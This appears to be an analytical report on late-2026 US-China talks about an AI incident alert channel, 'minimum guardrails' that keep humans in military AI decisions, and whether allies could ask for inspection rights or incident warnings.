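The Trump administration has supported more openness between the United States and China, at least about accidents. On 20 September, after talks with Chinese officials in New York, Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Sedensky, he said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not cover export controls on chips.

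Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

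On 10 November Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

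Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. In an interview with NBC, Trump said they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that humans should always take part in such decisions (AsiaOne). The published accounts mention no way for either country to check that the other is keeping this promise.

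At the summit's main session, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully. He then said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the same speech, has him opposing "globalist" regulation instead. The difference matters to an ally because Trump might still let outside inspectors check a few simple rules if he only dislikes strict ones, but would object to the inspectors themselves if he dislikes globalist ones.

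These statements are compatible if "guardrails" means warnings, tests before release and a few forbidden uses. A halt would go much further, and Trump seemed to rule one out at the summit. His position could change, since he accepted the incident channel within days of Bessent's proposal. But even if his administration signed a halt, it would probably prefer reciprocal inspections with China to inspections by allies, because it would want to see inside Chinese data centres.

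Washington is already asking other governments to restrict the use of chips on their territory. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, it moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). If an ally agreed to monitor its data centres' users for the sake of American security, it could reasonably ask for some right to check American data centres.

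Allies could also ask for the incident warnings that China is due to receive. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky's news agency that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea belong to the G20 and could make the request at its summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.
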